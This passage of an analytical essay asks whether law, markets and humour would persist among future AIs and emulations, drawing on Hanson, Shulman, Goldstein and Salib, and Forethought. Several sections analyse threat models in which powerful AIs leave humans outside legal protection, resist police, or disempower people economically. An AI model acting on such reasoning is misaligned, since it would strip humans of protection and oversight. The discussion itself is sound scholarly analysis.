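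The proof also assumes that the parties can't read each other's minds. A boycott is informative only because others are unsure whether the boycotter still supports the rules. Minds that could inspect each other would already know. They might promise to punish breaches, and others could verify those promises by reading their code. This would serve the same purpose as the boycott, and perhaps as some of what happens in a courtroom, though they would still need to agree on what counts as a breach.

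Medieval Iceland, one of Hadfield and Weingast's examples, came close to this arrangement. From about 930 to 1262 it had no king, army or police. Chieftains and farmers met each summer at an assembly, the Althing, where an official called the lawspeaker recited a third of the law. Courts gave judgment, but the winner had to enforce it himself with help from his kin and chieftain. If the loser defied the court, he became an outlaw, and anyone could kill him without owing compensation. Around 1005 the Icelanders added a Fifth Court for cases that had deadlocked in the other courts, which fits the claim that such a system needs a final arbiter.

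The economist David Friedman, in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), pointed out that in medieval Iceland a victim too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to someone stronger. He estimated that even during the civil wars that ended this legal system, violence killed Icelanders at roughly the US murder rate of his day. That estimate depends on sagas, which probably missed some deaths among obscure people. The system failed after a few families had gathered most of the chieftaincies and begun to fight for control of the island. Iceland is good evidence that law can last for three centuries without a state, though its settlers didn't invent law independently, since they had known similar assemblies in Norway.

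### When agents need law

Agents need law when there are several of them, their aims conflict, none can dictate to the rest, and peace is worth more to them than fighting. Each of these conditions could fail in the far future.

The first seems likely to hold in any civilisation that spreads through space. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so distant parts would have to make their own decisions. They would also have less to quarrel about with each other, so neighbours would need law most.

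Conflicting aims are more common than conflicting values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a blog post replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson observed that rivalry can get worse as people become more alike. If you like sea views and your richer neighbours prefer mountains, their wealth does little to raise the price of a house by the sea. Beings with identical tastes would bid against each other for everything scarce. Their aims would stop conflicting only if they all wanted the same outcomes, regardless of who enjoyed them.

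The third condition fails under a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency might still issue rules to its subjects, but it wouldn't need their support to enforce them, and Hadfield and Weingast doubt that a tyrant's orders usually count as law. Iceland's history suggests that the condition can also fail gradually, as power becomes concentrated.

Peace, the last condition, has looked valuable to most humans because war is likely to kill them. Some future beings might not mind.

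### Copies that share their aims

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related ems whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A group's owners could save a loyal, well-rested em, run a thousand copies of it for an hour's work, and delete them before their experiences changed their loyalties. Because the copies would all have the same motives, Shulman thought they could solve their collective problems without law. For example, a firm that had trained an excellent em would normally want something like copyright, to stop others copying the em so much that its wages collapsed. A group with shared, stable aims could instead limit how many copies it made of itself.

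Shulman still saw a need for rules and enforcement between groups. He wrote that if two rival nations were each run by copies of a different em, a treaty to limit dangerous technology would fail without inspections. He proposed teams of inspectors from both sides, any of whom could raise the alarm. The inspectors would send only short, public messages and regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that neither side could use them as spies. This arrangement has all three parts of law as defined above. Shulman added that more and more groups could join until they all formed a singleton, in which case law between groups would have helped create a world that no longer needed it.

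He also gave a reason to worry about the last condition. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe. For a group that deletes and replaces its members every day, Shulman argued, it would be no worse than normal turnover, provided the spoils paid for new hardware. To deter such a group, an enemy would have to threaten something the group does care about, such as its saved copies.

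Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder and less useful than Shulman supposed. He wrote that successful systems in both biology and business enforce loyalty on small scales but achieve much less of it on large ones. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so a group that keeps restarting from a single em would innovate less. Even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. And since a group would need property rights to protect it from other groups' ems, it could extend them to its own members with little extra effort.

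The last point is less convincing for the groups that Shulman described. Property rights depend on penalties, and it is hard to deter a copy that expects to be deleted within the hour and doesn't object. These copies need something to keep them from interfering with each other, but it would be more like a rota than a law.

The Soviet legal theorist Evgeny Pashukanis drew much the same distinction in *The General Theory of Law and Marxism* (1924). He noted that a railway timetable regulates traffic in a different sense from the rules on what the railway owes a customer whose freight it has lost. He thought law existed because separate owners exchange goods, and that a society that owned everything in common and shared one purpose would need only rules like the timetable. Other Marxists of the time also expected law to wither away along with the state.

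The Bolsheviks abolished the old courts within weeks of taking power in 1917, and told the new judges to rely on decrees and their revolutionary conscience. After allowing private trade to return, they adopted civil and criminal codes in 1922. This fitted Pashukanis's theory, but law didn't wither when Stalin suppressed private trade again at the end of the decade. In 1931 the government set up tribunals, called State Arbitration, for disputes between enterprises that all belonged to the state. Stalin declared in 1936 that the country needed stable laws more than ever, and the following year the authorities had Pashukanis shot.

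Believers in the theory could fairly answer that it concerned a society without classes or scarcity, which the Soviet Union never became. The tribunals still show that officially shared aims were not enough to make law unnecessary. The enterprises had one owner and one official plan, but their managers had separate targets, and a manager who missed a target because another factory had sent faulty steel wanted that factory to take the blame. To do without law, Shulman's copies would have to actually share their aims, and keep sharing them as their tasks diverged.

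### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson has long used law to argue that people worry too much about whether future minds will share their values. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, by Richard Hanania, lists the October 2009 post "Prefer Law to Values" among Hanson's main writings on AI alignment. In it, Hanson asked readers to imagine being forced to move to another country of their choice. He expected them to want friends nearby, demand for their skills, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence. He doubted that they would look for a nation of weak or stupid people, or study surveys of what the locals value.

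He thought that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should choose them as we would immigrants, and want them to be able and law-abiding. Later, when humans have little to offer an employer, we would be more like someone choosing a country to retire in, and would mostly need the robots to respect our property. If they kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, he expected humans to have a long and comfortable future on the edge of a strange and very rich civilisation.

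In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson separated three reasons to fear beings unlike ourselves. The first is an old fear of strangers, which made sense when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. Trade, contracts and treaties have made this fear largely obsolete, and these require only that strangers can translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect. The second is that richer strangers will outbid us for scarce goods. The third is war and theft, and he thought our defences against these depend far more on making commitments and monitoring each other than on empathy or similarity.

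A respondent on the forum LessWrong supported Hanson's conclusion for a different reason. If a mind is much cleverer than you, you can't predict how it will pursue its aims, so you can't easily infer them from its actions. Checking whether it follows a simple rule is much easier. People already treat large organisations this way. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its staff the breaks the law requires, but could hardly establish that its policy on breaks was the best one for everybody. The respondent conceded that a powerful mind that wanted you to flourish would be better than one that merely traded with you, and that values would matter most if a single AI quickly became so powerful that only its programmer had a say.

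Aaronson rejected the priority of law altogether. In Lantz's paraphrase, he called values "the fundamental thing". You can probably trust the laws of those who share enough of your values, but if their values are alien and they are powerful enough, no law will protect you. He gave the example of a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s, who might find a country's laws acceptable but would also have to consider its culture, because law and culture change together.

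Hanson replied with the example of corporations and government agencies, which he thought serve the public because law and competition force them to. Aaronson objected that these are made up of human beings, whom others can blame. Hanson said that the law makes those people answerable, and that AIs in the same posts would behave if the law could hold them to account too. He claimed there are many known ways to do this and we simply have not chosen among them, but Aaronson was sceptical.

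Hanson is right that human nature alone doesn't make officials behave. But a law can hold someone to account only if others are able and willing to impose its penalties, and Aaronson was asking about agents too strong for others to punish.

### Whom the law would cover

Hanson answers this worry by arguing that the strong need law among themselves, and that the same law could cover the weak. Hadfield and Weingast's model gives a reason for doubt. They imagined adding a third buyer, a peasant, whose boycott is not needed to deter the seller. The model would then allow a stable legal order that punished wrongs against the two elite buyers and ignored wrongs against the peasant. But if the seller might at any time depend on the peasant's business, the rules would have to cover the peasant too.

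Powerful agents could therefore leave weaker ones out at little cost if:

- they can punish each other's offences without the help of the weak
- a clear line separates the weak from everyone else, so that none of the strong fears being next
- what the weak own is worth more than their trade
- none of the strong has a stake in what the weak own, as a tenant or creditor might

Human societies have met these conditions for long periods. Courts in Virginia enforced contracts between planters for about two centuries while treating enslaved people as property. Ernst Fraenkel, who practised law in Berlin until 1938, described in *The Dual State* (1941) how German courts kept protecting ordinary business dealings while the Nazi regime acted without legal limit against Jews and political opponents. In both cases, the law kept working among the people it still covered despite excluding others.

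Retired humans in Hanson's later era would be badly placed on the first two counts. They would have little to contribute to enforcement, and few lines are clearer than the one between humans and machines. A foreign retiree today is safer, partly because local workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions with as few formal differences between them as possible. This would blur the line and give some of the strong a reason to protect the property of the weak.

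The strong might also want to protect the weak because they expect to become weak themselves. An AI that is powerful now will probably fall behind newer ones, so it would want a rule that lets the obsolete keep what they own. If the newer AIs expect the same fate, each generation has a reason to uphold the rule for the one before. Humans would be safe under this rule as long as the AIs saw them as the first obsolete generation, but they would be in danger if the AIs could make an exception for humans and still trust the rule to protect themselves.

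## Markets: exchange among agents who differ

Once agents have settled who owns what, they can exchange it. "Market" here means regular, voluntary exchange at rates that depend on supply and demand, with or without money. Economists credit markets with drawing out knowledge scattered among many people, moving scarce goods to those who will give up the most for them, and rewarding anyone who finds a better way to make something.

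A market needs scarcity, because nobody pays for what is free to all. It needs separate owners, because a sole owner has nobody to trade with. It also needs differences in what the owners want or can do. Two farmers with the same tastes and the same wheat gain nothing by swapping sacks, but they could create a reason to trade if one of them raised pigs instead.

### Prices with and without exchange

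The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. A central office never receives this knowledge, because statistics combine things that differ in location or quality. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which happened. Most users can learn most of what they need from the price, but a firm deciding whether to redesign its cans also needs to know the cause, to judge how long the shortage will last.

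Hayek thought that even a single mind running a small economy would need something like prices. It would attach a number to each scarce resource to show how much depended on it, and consult those numbers instead of reworking the whole plan after every change. If one more tonne of tin would let a planner make 5,000 more cans, tin has a price of 5,000 cans a tonne, even though nobody has bought or sold any. A singleton could use such prices throughout its economy without having a market, so prices of this kind are more likely to last than exchange is.

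### The boundary between firms and markets

Even market economies contain a great deal of planning. A worker who moves from one department to another usually goes because a manager told him to, not because the second department outbid the first. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to discover the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. They often can't say in advance exactly what they will need, so they hire someone on a contract that sets only the limits of the orders they may give.

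Organising work inside a firm also has costs. As the firm grows, its managers make more mistakes, and each extra transaction becomes harder to organise. Coase concluded that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

Cheaper computation lowers both costs, so it could move the boundary either way. The figures below are invented and assume that each extra transaction costs a little more to organise than the last.

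| Case | Market cost of a transaction | Cost of organising the *n*th transaction inside | Transactions inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £5.00 | £1.00 + 1p × *n* | 400 |
| Only market costs halve | £2.50 | £1.00 + 1p × *n* | 150 |
| Both costs halve | £2.50 | £0.50 + 0.5p × *n* | 400 |
| Market costs halve, inside costs fall by 90% | £2.50 | £0.10 + 0.1p × *n* | 2,400 |

Coase argued that the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, and the same is true of AI. AI agents that compare offers and draft contracts would shrink firms, while AI managers that could oversee a thousand departments would enlarge them. A group of copied brain emulations (ems) acting as one body would be an extreme case of easy internal organisation. The boundary between firms and markets can also move back. Coase cited Russia, where factories lost their purpose when bonded labour ended and regained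 it when powered machinery brought workers together again.

Markets would disappear only if organising work within a firm stayed cheaper than trading until one firm ran everything. Coase expected the cost of organising to rise with distance, so a single firm is plausible for a planet but much less so for a galaxy.

### Whether the case for markets would survive

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that democratically governed markets are the best institutions for the far future. They identify what the standard arguments for markets and democracy assume, and ask whether AI, the settlement of space or extreme growth would make those assumptions false. They conclude that most of the arguments still hold and that some get stronger.

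*Will Law, Markets, Humour and Love Last into the Far Future?* begins its discussion of markets with central planning. AI could process far more information than Soviet planners could, but a planner still has to get the information, and much of it is tacit, meaning people can't put it into words. A tenant may be unable to say what a shorter commute is worth to her, but she reveals it when she chooses between two flats at different rents. On a stronger view, also taken from Hayek, the information doesn't exist until she faces the choice.

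This reply is good for minds like ours but weaker for minds that others can copy. A planner could have a copy of an em choose between the flats and record its choice, without anyone renting a flat.

Goldstein and Salib's second reply is based on two theorems of welfare economics. Markets that are competitive and free of failures such as monopoly and pollution reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. A government can also reach any efficient distribution by transferring wealth first and then letting people trade. So a perfect planner could at best equal a perfect market. But equal results give nobody a reason to keep the market. Goldstein and Salib accept that a planner would be better if it cost less to run, so the choice again depends on Coase's comparison of costs. They add, reasonably, that people choosing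 institutions now can't assume that a perfect planner will arrive.

The next threat is concentrated ownership. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought warn that whoever first reaches the resources of space might keep them. Goldstein and Salib compare this with Marx's prediction that industrial wealth would pile up in a few hands until the system broke. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, but neither dominates its industry today. Owners gain by selling to whoever can make the best use of a resource, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and democracies can break up monopolies.

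Their argument is stronger on who will use a resource than on who will be rich. Someone who sells an asteroid gives up control of it but keeps the proceeds, so trade alone won't undo an unequal start. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that fellow economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong about runaway inequality in the past but right about the future, because full automation would let capital replace labour. Even extreme inequality would not end markets as long as more than one owner remained.

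Falling transaction costs should help markets. AI could make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. In the limit, where bargaining is free and everyone is fully informed, the Coase theorem implies that the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Suppose a factory's smoke does £100 of damage and a filter costs £60. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter to avoid paying them £100. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours will pay for the filter. News of prices still couldn't travel between stars faster than light, so settled space would have many local markets with slow links between them.

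Goldstein and Salib also doubt that scarcity will end. Even if people's wants have a limit, people might approach it forever without reaching it, and so still prefer a little more of one thing to a little more of another. If the population keeps growing, each person's share may not be vast. Some goods, such as the best view of a particular bay, stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. But if the remaining wants are slight, few trades will be worth the trouble unless trading is almost free. If useful discoveries ran out, markets would no longer be needed to reward discovery, though they could still allocate goods.

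Goldstein and Salib examine five arguments for democracy. They think the argument that voters pool their knowledge will weaken as individual forecasts improve, but that the other four hold up better. One is that leaders who need many supporters find it cheapest to please them with public goods, such as roads and research. Another is that elections let the rich make a believable promise to keep sharing wealth after the threat of revolt has passed. The last two are that voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and that groups with different values can compromise. Goldstein and Salib mainly worry that AIs are cheap to copy and easy to tune, so if each AI had one vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy the election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely obey their owners, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, and putting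 such rules in a constitution.

These arguments concern which institutions would be best, and do not show that anyone will keep them. A fairly simple mechanism sustains markets: two owners trade because each expects to gain, whatever the trade does for society. Democracy is less secure, because a ruler who can manage without voters may gain by ignoring them. One possibility raised in an interview about Forethought's paper *Liberalism Forever* is that advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive, since loyal AI officials and soldiers would remove the ruler's need for human supporters. An autocracy could still keep its markets, so markets and democracy, the two halves of the paper's liberalism, may have quite different prospects.

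### When owners have nothing to trade

Separate owners of scarce things may still have no reason to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse considered such a case in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), where agents have preferences that are linear in resources and do not discount the future. A second galaxy is worth as much to them as the first, and a galaxy later is worth as much as one now. Most human wants aren't like this, which is why someone with ten loaves will swap one for some cheese. But very rich agents might satisfy their ordinary wants and be left mainly with linear ones.

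Imagine two civilisations that each own 50 of the 100 galaxies within reach. One wants as many galaxies as possible full of temples, and the other wants as many as possible full of music. If the first hands over a galaxy, it loses a galaxy's worth of temples, so it will agree only if it gets back something worth at least as much. The second can offer only galaxies, and it won't give up more than it receives, so they stay at 50 each.

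Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the stock of resources as fixed. Agents can enlarge it by specialising and inventing, without agreeing on how to use it. Suppose each civilisation needs an engine to reach its galaxies and a converter to put them to use. The temple-builders can design the engine in two years and the converter in six, while the musicians need six years for the engine and two for the converter. For each year of delay, the expansion of the universe carries one of each side's galaxies out of reach.

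| Arrangement | Years before setting out | Galaxies left to each |
|---|---|---|
| Each side designs both | 8 | 42 |
| Each designs one and they swap designs | 2 | 48 |

Both sides gain six galaxies, even though neither minds waiting for its own sake. The figures greatly exaggerate the loss from delay, since cosmic expansion removes only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies each year. Designs that got more out of each galaxy might bring larger gains. But the reply works only while there is something left to discover or produce, because once both sides have every design worth having, they are back to dividing a fixed stock.

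The Forethought essay is also more cautious than Goldstein and Salib's summary of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call mutual gains between such agents "especially unlikely", but not impossible. The two sides might find a hybrid good that serves both aims. For example, those who value bliss and those who value wisdom could create beings who have both. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that trade could continue in a very advanced society because some groups may care more than others about particular places, having things soon, or avoiding risk.

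A later essay, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, describes a case where even linear agents gain from cooperating. Each person values simulations of himself a thousand times as much as a good that everybody values. Without an agreement, each spends everything on his own simulations. If a million people agree to spend on the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as he could buy alone, and is a thousand times better off by his own standards. But each would do even better by letting the others pay, so the agreement would need enforcement and would look more like a tax than a market.

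### Where exchange has come back

One of the best-known cases of a market starting afresh comes from the Second World War prison camps for officers in Italy and Germany, which Radford (1945) described in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* after being a prisoner there. Each camp usually held between 1,200 and 2,500 men. They received roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels but had different tastes, so non-smokers swapped cigarettes for chocolate. Within about a month the prisoners knew what most goods were worth and quoted the values in cigarettes. They went on to develop credit, a coffee stall with hired labour, and separate prices for "bread now" and "bread Thursday". A man who spoke Urdu made a living by buying meat from Sikh prisoners and selling them butter and jam.

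The camp also tried planning. Its shop recommended prices, and officials could cross out any notice that strayed more than 5% from them. This worked until August 1944, when supplies of parcels and cigarettes halved. German margarine, which had been worthless while there was Canadian butter, became valuable. Officials raised and lowered the whole scale but seldom changed one price relative to another, and black-market sales grew until the officials gave up. Hayek's account predicts this when prices can't follow changes in scarcity. Most prisoners resented middlemen and believed in a just price, but they still traded.

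Radford thought the market had arisen from immediate needs and "not by conscious imitation". That is hard to accept entirely, since the men had used money all their lives and named their notice boards Exchange and Mart, after a British paper of small advertisements. The camp is better evidence of how quickly people who know markets will rebuild one than of what minds with no experience of markets would do. The trading ended when American troops arrived in April 1945, and Radford noted that abundant supplies made economic organisation redundant.

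Plants and fungi are a more distant case. In 1994 the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed treating some kinds of cooperation as markets, in which each side chooses among partners and the terms depend on how many partners are available. Many plants supply sugars to fungi on their roots and get phosphorus in return. In 2011 Toby Kiers and colleagues traced labelled carbon from plants into three species of fungus and found that more of it went to the species that delivered more phosphorus. The fungi in turn gave more phosphorus to roots that supplied more sugar. In 2019 Matthew Whiteside, Kiers and others tagged phosphorus with glowing particles and watched a fungus move it from patches where it was plentiful to patches where it was scarce and the fungus got more carbon in return.

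The terms of exchange are not always so even. In 2012, Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum connected by a shared fungal network. The sorghum supplied most of the carbon, but the flax received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus that passed through the network. Rates of exchange can evidently arise without human minds, but plants and fungi have no property, promises or money, so they form a market only in a very broad sense.

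Artificial agents are closer to the minds in question. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Michael Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind described agents that learned by trial and error, without any human text, in a simulated world of apples and bananas. Some were better at gathering one fruit but preferred to eat the other. They learned to trade, and the exchange rates shifted with supply and demand, as in textbook economics. Where rates differed between regions, some agents learned to carry fruit from where it traded for less to where it traded for more. But the researchers had given them an action for making offers, and the software completed any two offers that matched, so the agents didn't have to invent barter or guard against theft. The result suggests that prices emerge readily once separate owners with different wants can exchange safely,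 whatever kind of mind they have.

Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge also offers evidence against markets being necessary. After taking the country in 1975, the Khmer Rouge abolished money, closed the markets and blew up the central bank. People still risked their lives to exchange gold and clothes for rice in secret. Open trading returned after the Vietnamese army overthrew the regime in 1979, and rice and gold served as money until the new government issued a currency in 1980. Force had suppressed open trading for less than four years, during which perhaps a fifth of the population died. The episode shows how strong the need for exchange was, though Cambodians, like Radford's fellow prisoners, already knew what a market was.

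The Inca empire is a more serious counter-example because it worked. It governed perhaps ten million people, took its taxes in labour, kept accounts on knotted cords, and fed armies from state storehouses. The anthropologist John Murra argued that Andean communities settled some of their own members at different altitudes to get the products of each, which made much trade unnecessary. Others think the claim that the empire had no markets is overstated. In 1970 María Rostworowski published a colonial document that mentions 6,000 merchants at Chincha, on the coast, and Frank Salomon later described specialist traders in what is now Ecuador. Scholars still dispute how many traders there were and how freely they dealt.

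Even on the more generous estimates of market exchange, the Inca state moved much of its food and cloth by command and obligation. The empire lasted only about a century before the Spanish conquest, so nobody knows whether markets would eventually have become dominant. But the empire is good evidence that a large and complex society can give exchange only a minor role. It is therefore safer to forecast some exchange than an economy that depends on it.

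### Whom a surviving market would serve

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets might last but stop doing much for people. Economies and governments now serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AIs did that work better, wages could fall below what people need to live on, and markets would increasingly serve activities driven by AIs. Taxes could prevent starvation, but a state funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

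Goldstein and Salib question the forecast about wages. Even if AIs were better at every job, it could make sense to leave some jobs to humans so that the AIs could spend their time on more valuable work. Wages would then depend on what that AI time was worth elsewhere, and could be high. They accept that this reverses if AIs and humans compete for scarce inputs that humans need to live, such as land or energy. This happened to working horses in the twentieth century. They could still haul loads, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed and stabling.

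If wages do collapse, Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution. People with money to spend would remain customers, so firms would go on making what they wanted, whoever did the work. They also think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. It draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of governments that live mainly on income from abroad, which a few people can collect. A government that taxed AIs owned by its citizens would depend on those citizens for revenue, and they could threaten to shut the AIs down. If a single company owned all the AIs, a democratic majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over.

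The point about customers is sound, because a market responds to spending, whoever does the work. The comparison with a strike is weaker, because a government could seize a data centre and keep it running but can't easily seize a striking worker's skill. A vote to take over the company would have little effect if the company's AIs could resist the police. Redistribution would be secure only while people kept enough political power to insist on it, and they could no longer get that power by withholding their labour.

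## Humour: play, error-checking and display

Law and markets are arrangements between agents, and simple software agents have already learned to trade. It is less obvious why a different kind of body would laugh, since laughter is something a human body does. People also use the word "laughter" loosely for three things, each of which could last without the others. Laughter proper is a signal, a burst of short, rhythmic, breathy sounds. Amusement is a feeling, and humour is what causes it, such as a joke or a dignified man sitting on his hat.

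Jokes, amusement and laughter already occur separately in people. The neuroscientist Robert Provine collected 1,200 laughs from ordinary conversations and found that fewer than a fifth followed anything like a joke. Some epileptic seizures make people laugh without amusing them. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that a weak current applied to a teenage patient's brain, during tests for epilepsy surgery, made her laugh and feel amused. She attributed this to whatever she was looking at, including the doctors. Someone reading a comic novel alone may be amused without laughing. Laughs also differ from each other, and *Tickling induces a unique type of spontaneous laughter* reports that listeners can tell a tickled person's laugh from a laugh at a joke.

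Researchers have proposed four main functions for these behaviours. Each meets a need that other minds might have, and something else might meet that need instead.

| Function | Need | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Play signal | Showing that an apparent attack is harmless | An explicit message |
| Error-checking | Catching mistaken assumptions | A checking routine with no feeling |
| Display | Proving ability to mates or allies | A verified test |
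| Bonding | Keeping allies attached to each other | Contracts, or loyalty set by design |

### A sign that the attack is harmless

Young animals that wrestle and chase each other risk starting a real fight if one mistakes a playful bite for a serious one. Great apes pant and grunt during such games, much as children laugh. In 2009 Marina Davila-Ross, Michael Owren and Elke Zimmermann tested whether the two sounds have a common origin. They recorded about twenty young orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos, and three human infants, while people tickled them. They worked out which family tree would explain the differences in sound with the fewest evolutionary changes, and it matched the tree geneticists had drawn from DNA. *The Complexity and Phylogenetic Continuity of Laughter and Smiles in Hominids* infers from this that laughter began in play at least 10 to 16 million years ago.

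This is good evidence about where laughter came from, despite the small number of infants. But it also means that apes and humans count as a single case for a forecast.

More distant animals are a better guide. Winkler and Bryant (2021), in *Play vocalizations and human laughter*, searched published studies of animal play and found mentions of play sounds in 65 species, mostly mammals and a few birds. Popular Science's *Laughter is a key part of play for many animals* reports that 28 of these species made some sounds only in play. The count can't show what share of species have play sounds, since many of the sounds are quiet and field workers may have missed them. Rats make ultrasonic chirps when they play and when people tickle them, as *Tackling Hominin Tickling* notes. The kea, a New Zealand parrot, has a warbling call. When Raoul Schwing and colleagues played recordings of it to wild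 keas in 2017, the birds began to play.

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so they probably evolved their play sounds separately. Play signals have recurred, as sight and flight have, but their forms differ so much that a visitor would hardly recognise a warble or an ultrasonic chirp as laughter. Winkler and Bryant favour the theory that human laughter developed from the heavy breathing of animals at play. If they are right, a being without lungs would have no reason to make that sound.

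Human laughter is also unusually loud, which suggests that it has a use for people outside the game. In 2016 Gregory Bryant and colleagues played 966 people in 24 societies 48 clips, each about a second long, of two Americans laughing together. The two were either friends or had just met, and listeners guessed which with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Average accuracy in each society ranged from 53% to 67%. *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech* (Bryant, Wang and Fusaroli, 2020) reports an experiment in which shared laughter was a better clue to friendship than overlapping talk.

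The ability appears by five months of age. In *Five-month-old infants detect affiliation in colaughter*, Vouloumanos and Bryant (2019) showed infants a silent scene of two people being friendly or turning away from each other, then played laughter. The infants looked longer when the laughter didn't fit the scene. All this makes it likely that people inherit much of their response to laughter, but it doesn't make it likely that other kinds of mind would share it.

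In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Hanson and Kevin Simler gave their own version of the play account. They argued that people laugh to show they are playing, which lets them test the limits of a social rule and then say they were only joking. That excuse works only because nobody can be sure what the joker meant. Minds that could inspect each other's intentions could still play, but they would lose this use of laughter.

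Agents should still need a way to signal play wherever they practise hostile acts on each other. Companies already pay specialists to break into their computer networks as a test. Armies on manoeuvres begin radio messages by repeating the word "exercise", so that nobody mistakes a mock attack for a real one. The word serves as a play signal, though nobody finds it funny. An enemy could fake such a message more easily than a spontaneous laugh, but a cryptographic signature would solve that problem. Play might become rarer, since a firm that could copy a trained em wouldn't need to raise a child who learns by play-fighting.

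### A reward for catching a mistake

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that laughter helps people learn from faulty reasoning. In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), he argued that common-sense logic is too unreliable to trust and impossible to repair. For example, a child may reason that ten is nearly eleven, eleven is nearly twelve, and so on, until ten is nearly a hundred. Each step looks fine, and the child can't give up this kind of inference because it usually works, so the child has to learn not to repeat it too many times. Minsky supposed that people acquire perhaps millions of such prohibitions, which he called censors. A good censor detects the state of mind that comes just before a mistake and blocks the mistake before the person notices it.

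On Minsky's account, laughter helps to build censors. It is so disruptive that someone who is laughing can't pursue the absurd thought, but it also keeps attention on the thought long enough for a censor to form. That would explain why a joke is less funny the second time, but not why people never tire of jokes about sex. For those, Minsky had to suppose that the censors for sex learn unusually slowly.

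Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams developed a related theory in *Inside Jokes* (2011). People rarely have time to check everything, so they jump to conclusions, some of which are wrong. Looking for these errors takes effort that the brain could use for something else. They propose that people evolved to feel mirth when they find an error, and that this pleasure motivates the search.

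Greengross and Mankoff (2012), in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, list the theory's five conditions for humour. They also quote a joke about O'Reilly, who is on trial for armed robbery. When the jury finds him not guilty, he says, "Wonderful. Does that mean I can keep the money?" The conditions apply to it like this:

1. The listener has an active belief, that O'Reilly didn't do it.
2. The belief arrived covertly. Nobody said he was innocent, and the listener inferred it from the verdict without noticing.
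3. The listener takes the belief to be true.
4. O'Reilly's question reveals that it is false.
5. The discovery is harmless, so no stronger emotion drowns the pleasure. The shopkeeper he robbed might not laugh.

The second condition explains how jokes get spoiled. If the teller began by saying that juries sometimes free guilty men, the listener would consider the possibility openly and the last line would not be funny. In the Washington Examiner's *Hee Hee=MC2*, David Guaspari made the same point about a Charlie Chaplin gag in which a woman steps carefully over a banana peel and falls into an open manhole. The gag fails if someone in the next seat says beforehand that the woman thinks she only has to avoid the peel.

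Hurley and colleagues support the theory mostly by taking examples and finding the hidden assumption in each. Greengross and Mankoff objected that the theory is hard to test because independent judges have no agreed rules for identifying these assumptions. They also pointed out that people laugh at episodes of *Seinfeld* they have seen many times, when no assumption is left to overturn. Hurley and colleagues can answer that such viewers are laughing at the characters' mistakes. But the purpose of that pleasure is less clear, since correcting your own beliefs helps you more directly than noticing a fictional character's errors. Guaspari mentions the possibility that humour about others' mistakes began as a by-product.

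Hurley and colleagues applied their theory to artificial minds and concluded that for such a mind to reason as we do, "we must endow it with something like humor" and the other emotions that guide thinking (quoted in Simanaitis, 2013). Guaspari thought they were surely right. Minsky had made a similar claim in *Humor and Censorship*, in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he called humour's role in learning "practical and possibly essential".

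They are right that the need to check for errors is very general. Any reasoner with limited time will rely on assumptions it hasn't checked, and some will be wrong. But checking doesn't have to be enjoyable. Jon Doyle, an MIT researcher whose work Minsky cited, had already built a truth maintenance system, a program that stored each belief with the reasons for it. When two beliefs conflicted, the program traced their reasons back to the underlying assumptions and withdrew one, needing no reward because Doyle had written it to do this.

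A defender of *Inside Jokes* could reply that Doyle's program could check only the assumptions it had on record, while the ones that matter in a joke are those the listener never noticed making. The defender could also argue that a mind that chooses what to think about needs something to make it check its beliefs when it could be doing something else. Dennett came to think that emotion does this in people, and he called emotion "the control system of cognition" in an interview quoted in *In Memoriam* (Amir, 2025). Any flexible mind does seem likely to have some way of setting priorities, but it might involve no feeling, and people could then dispute whether it was amusement at all.

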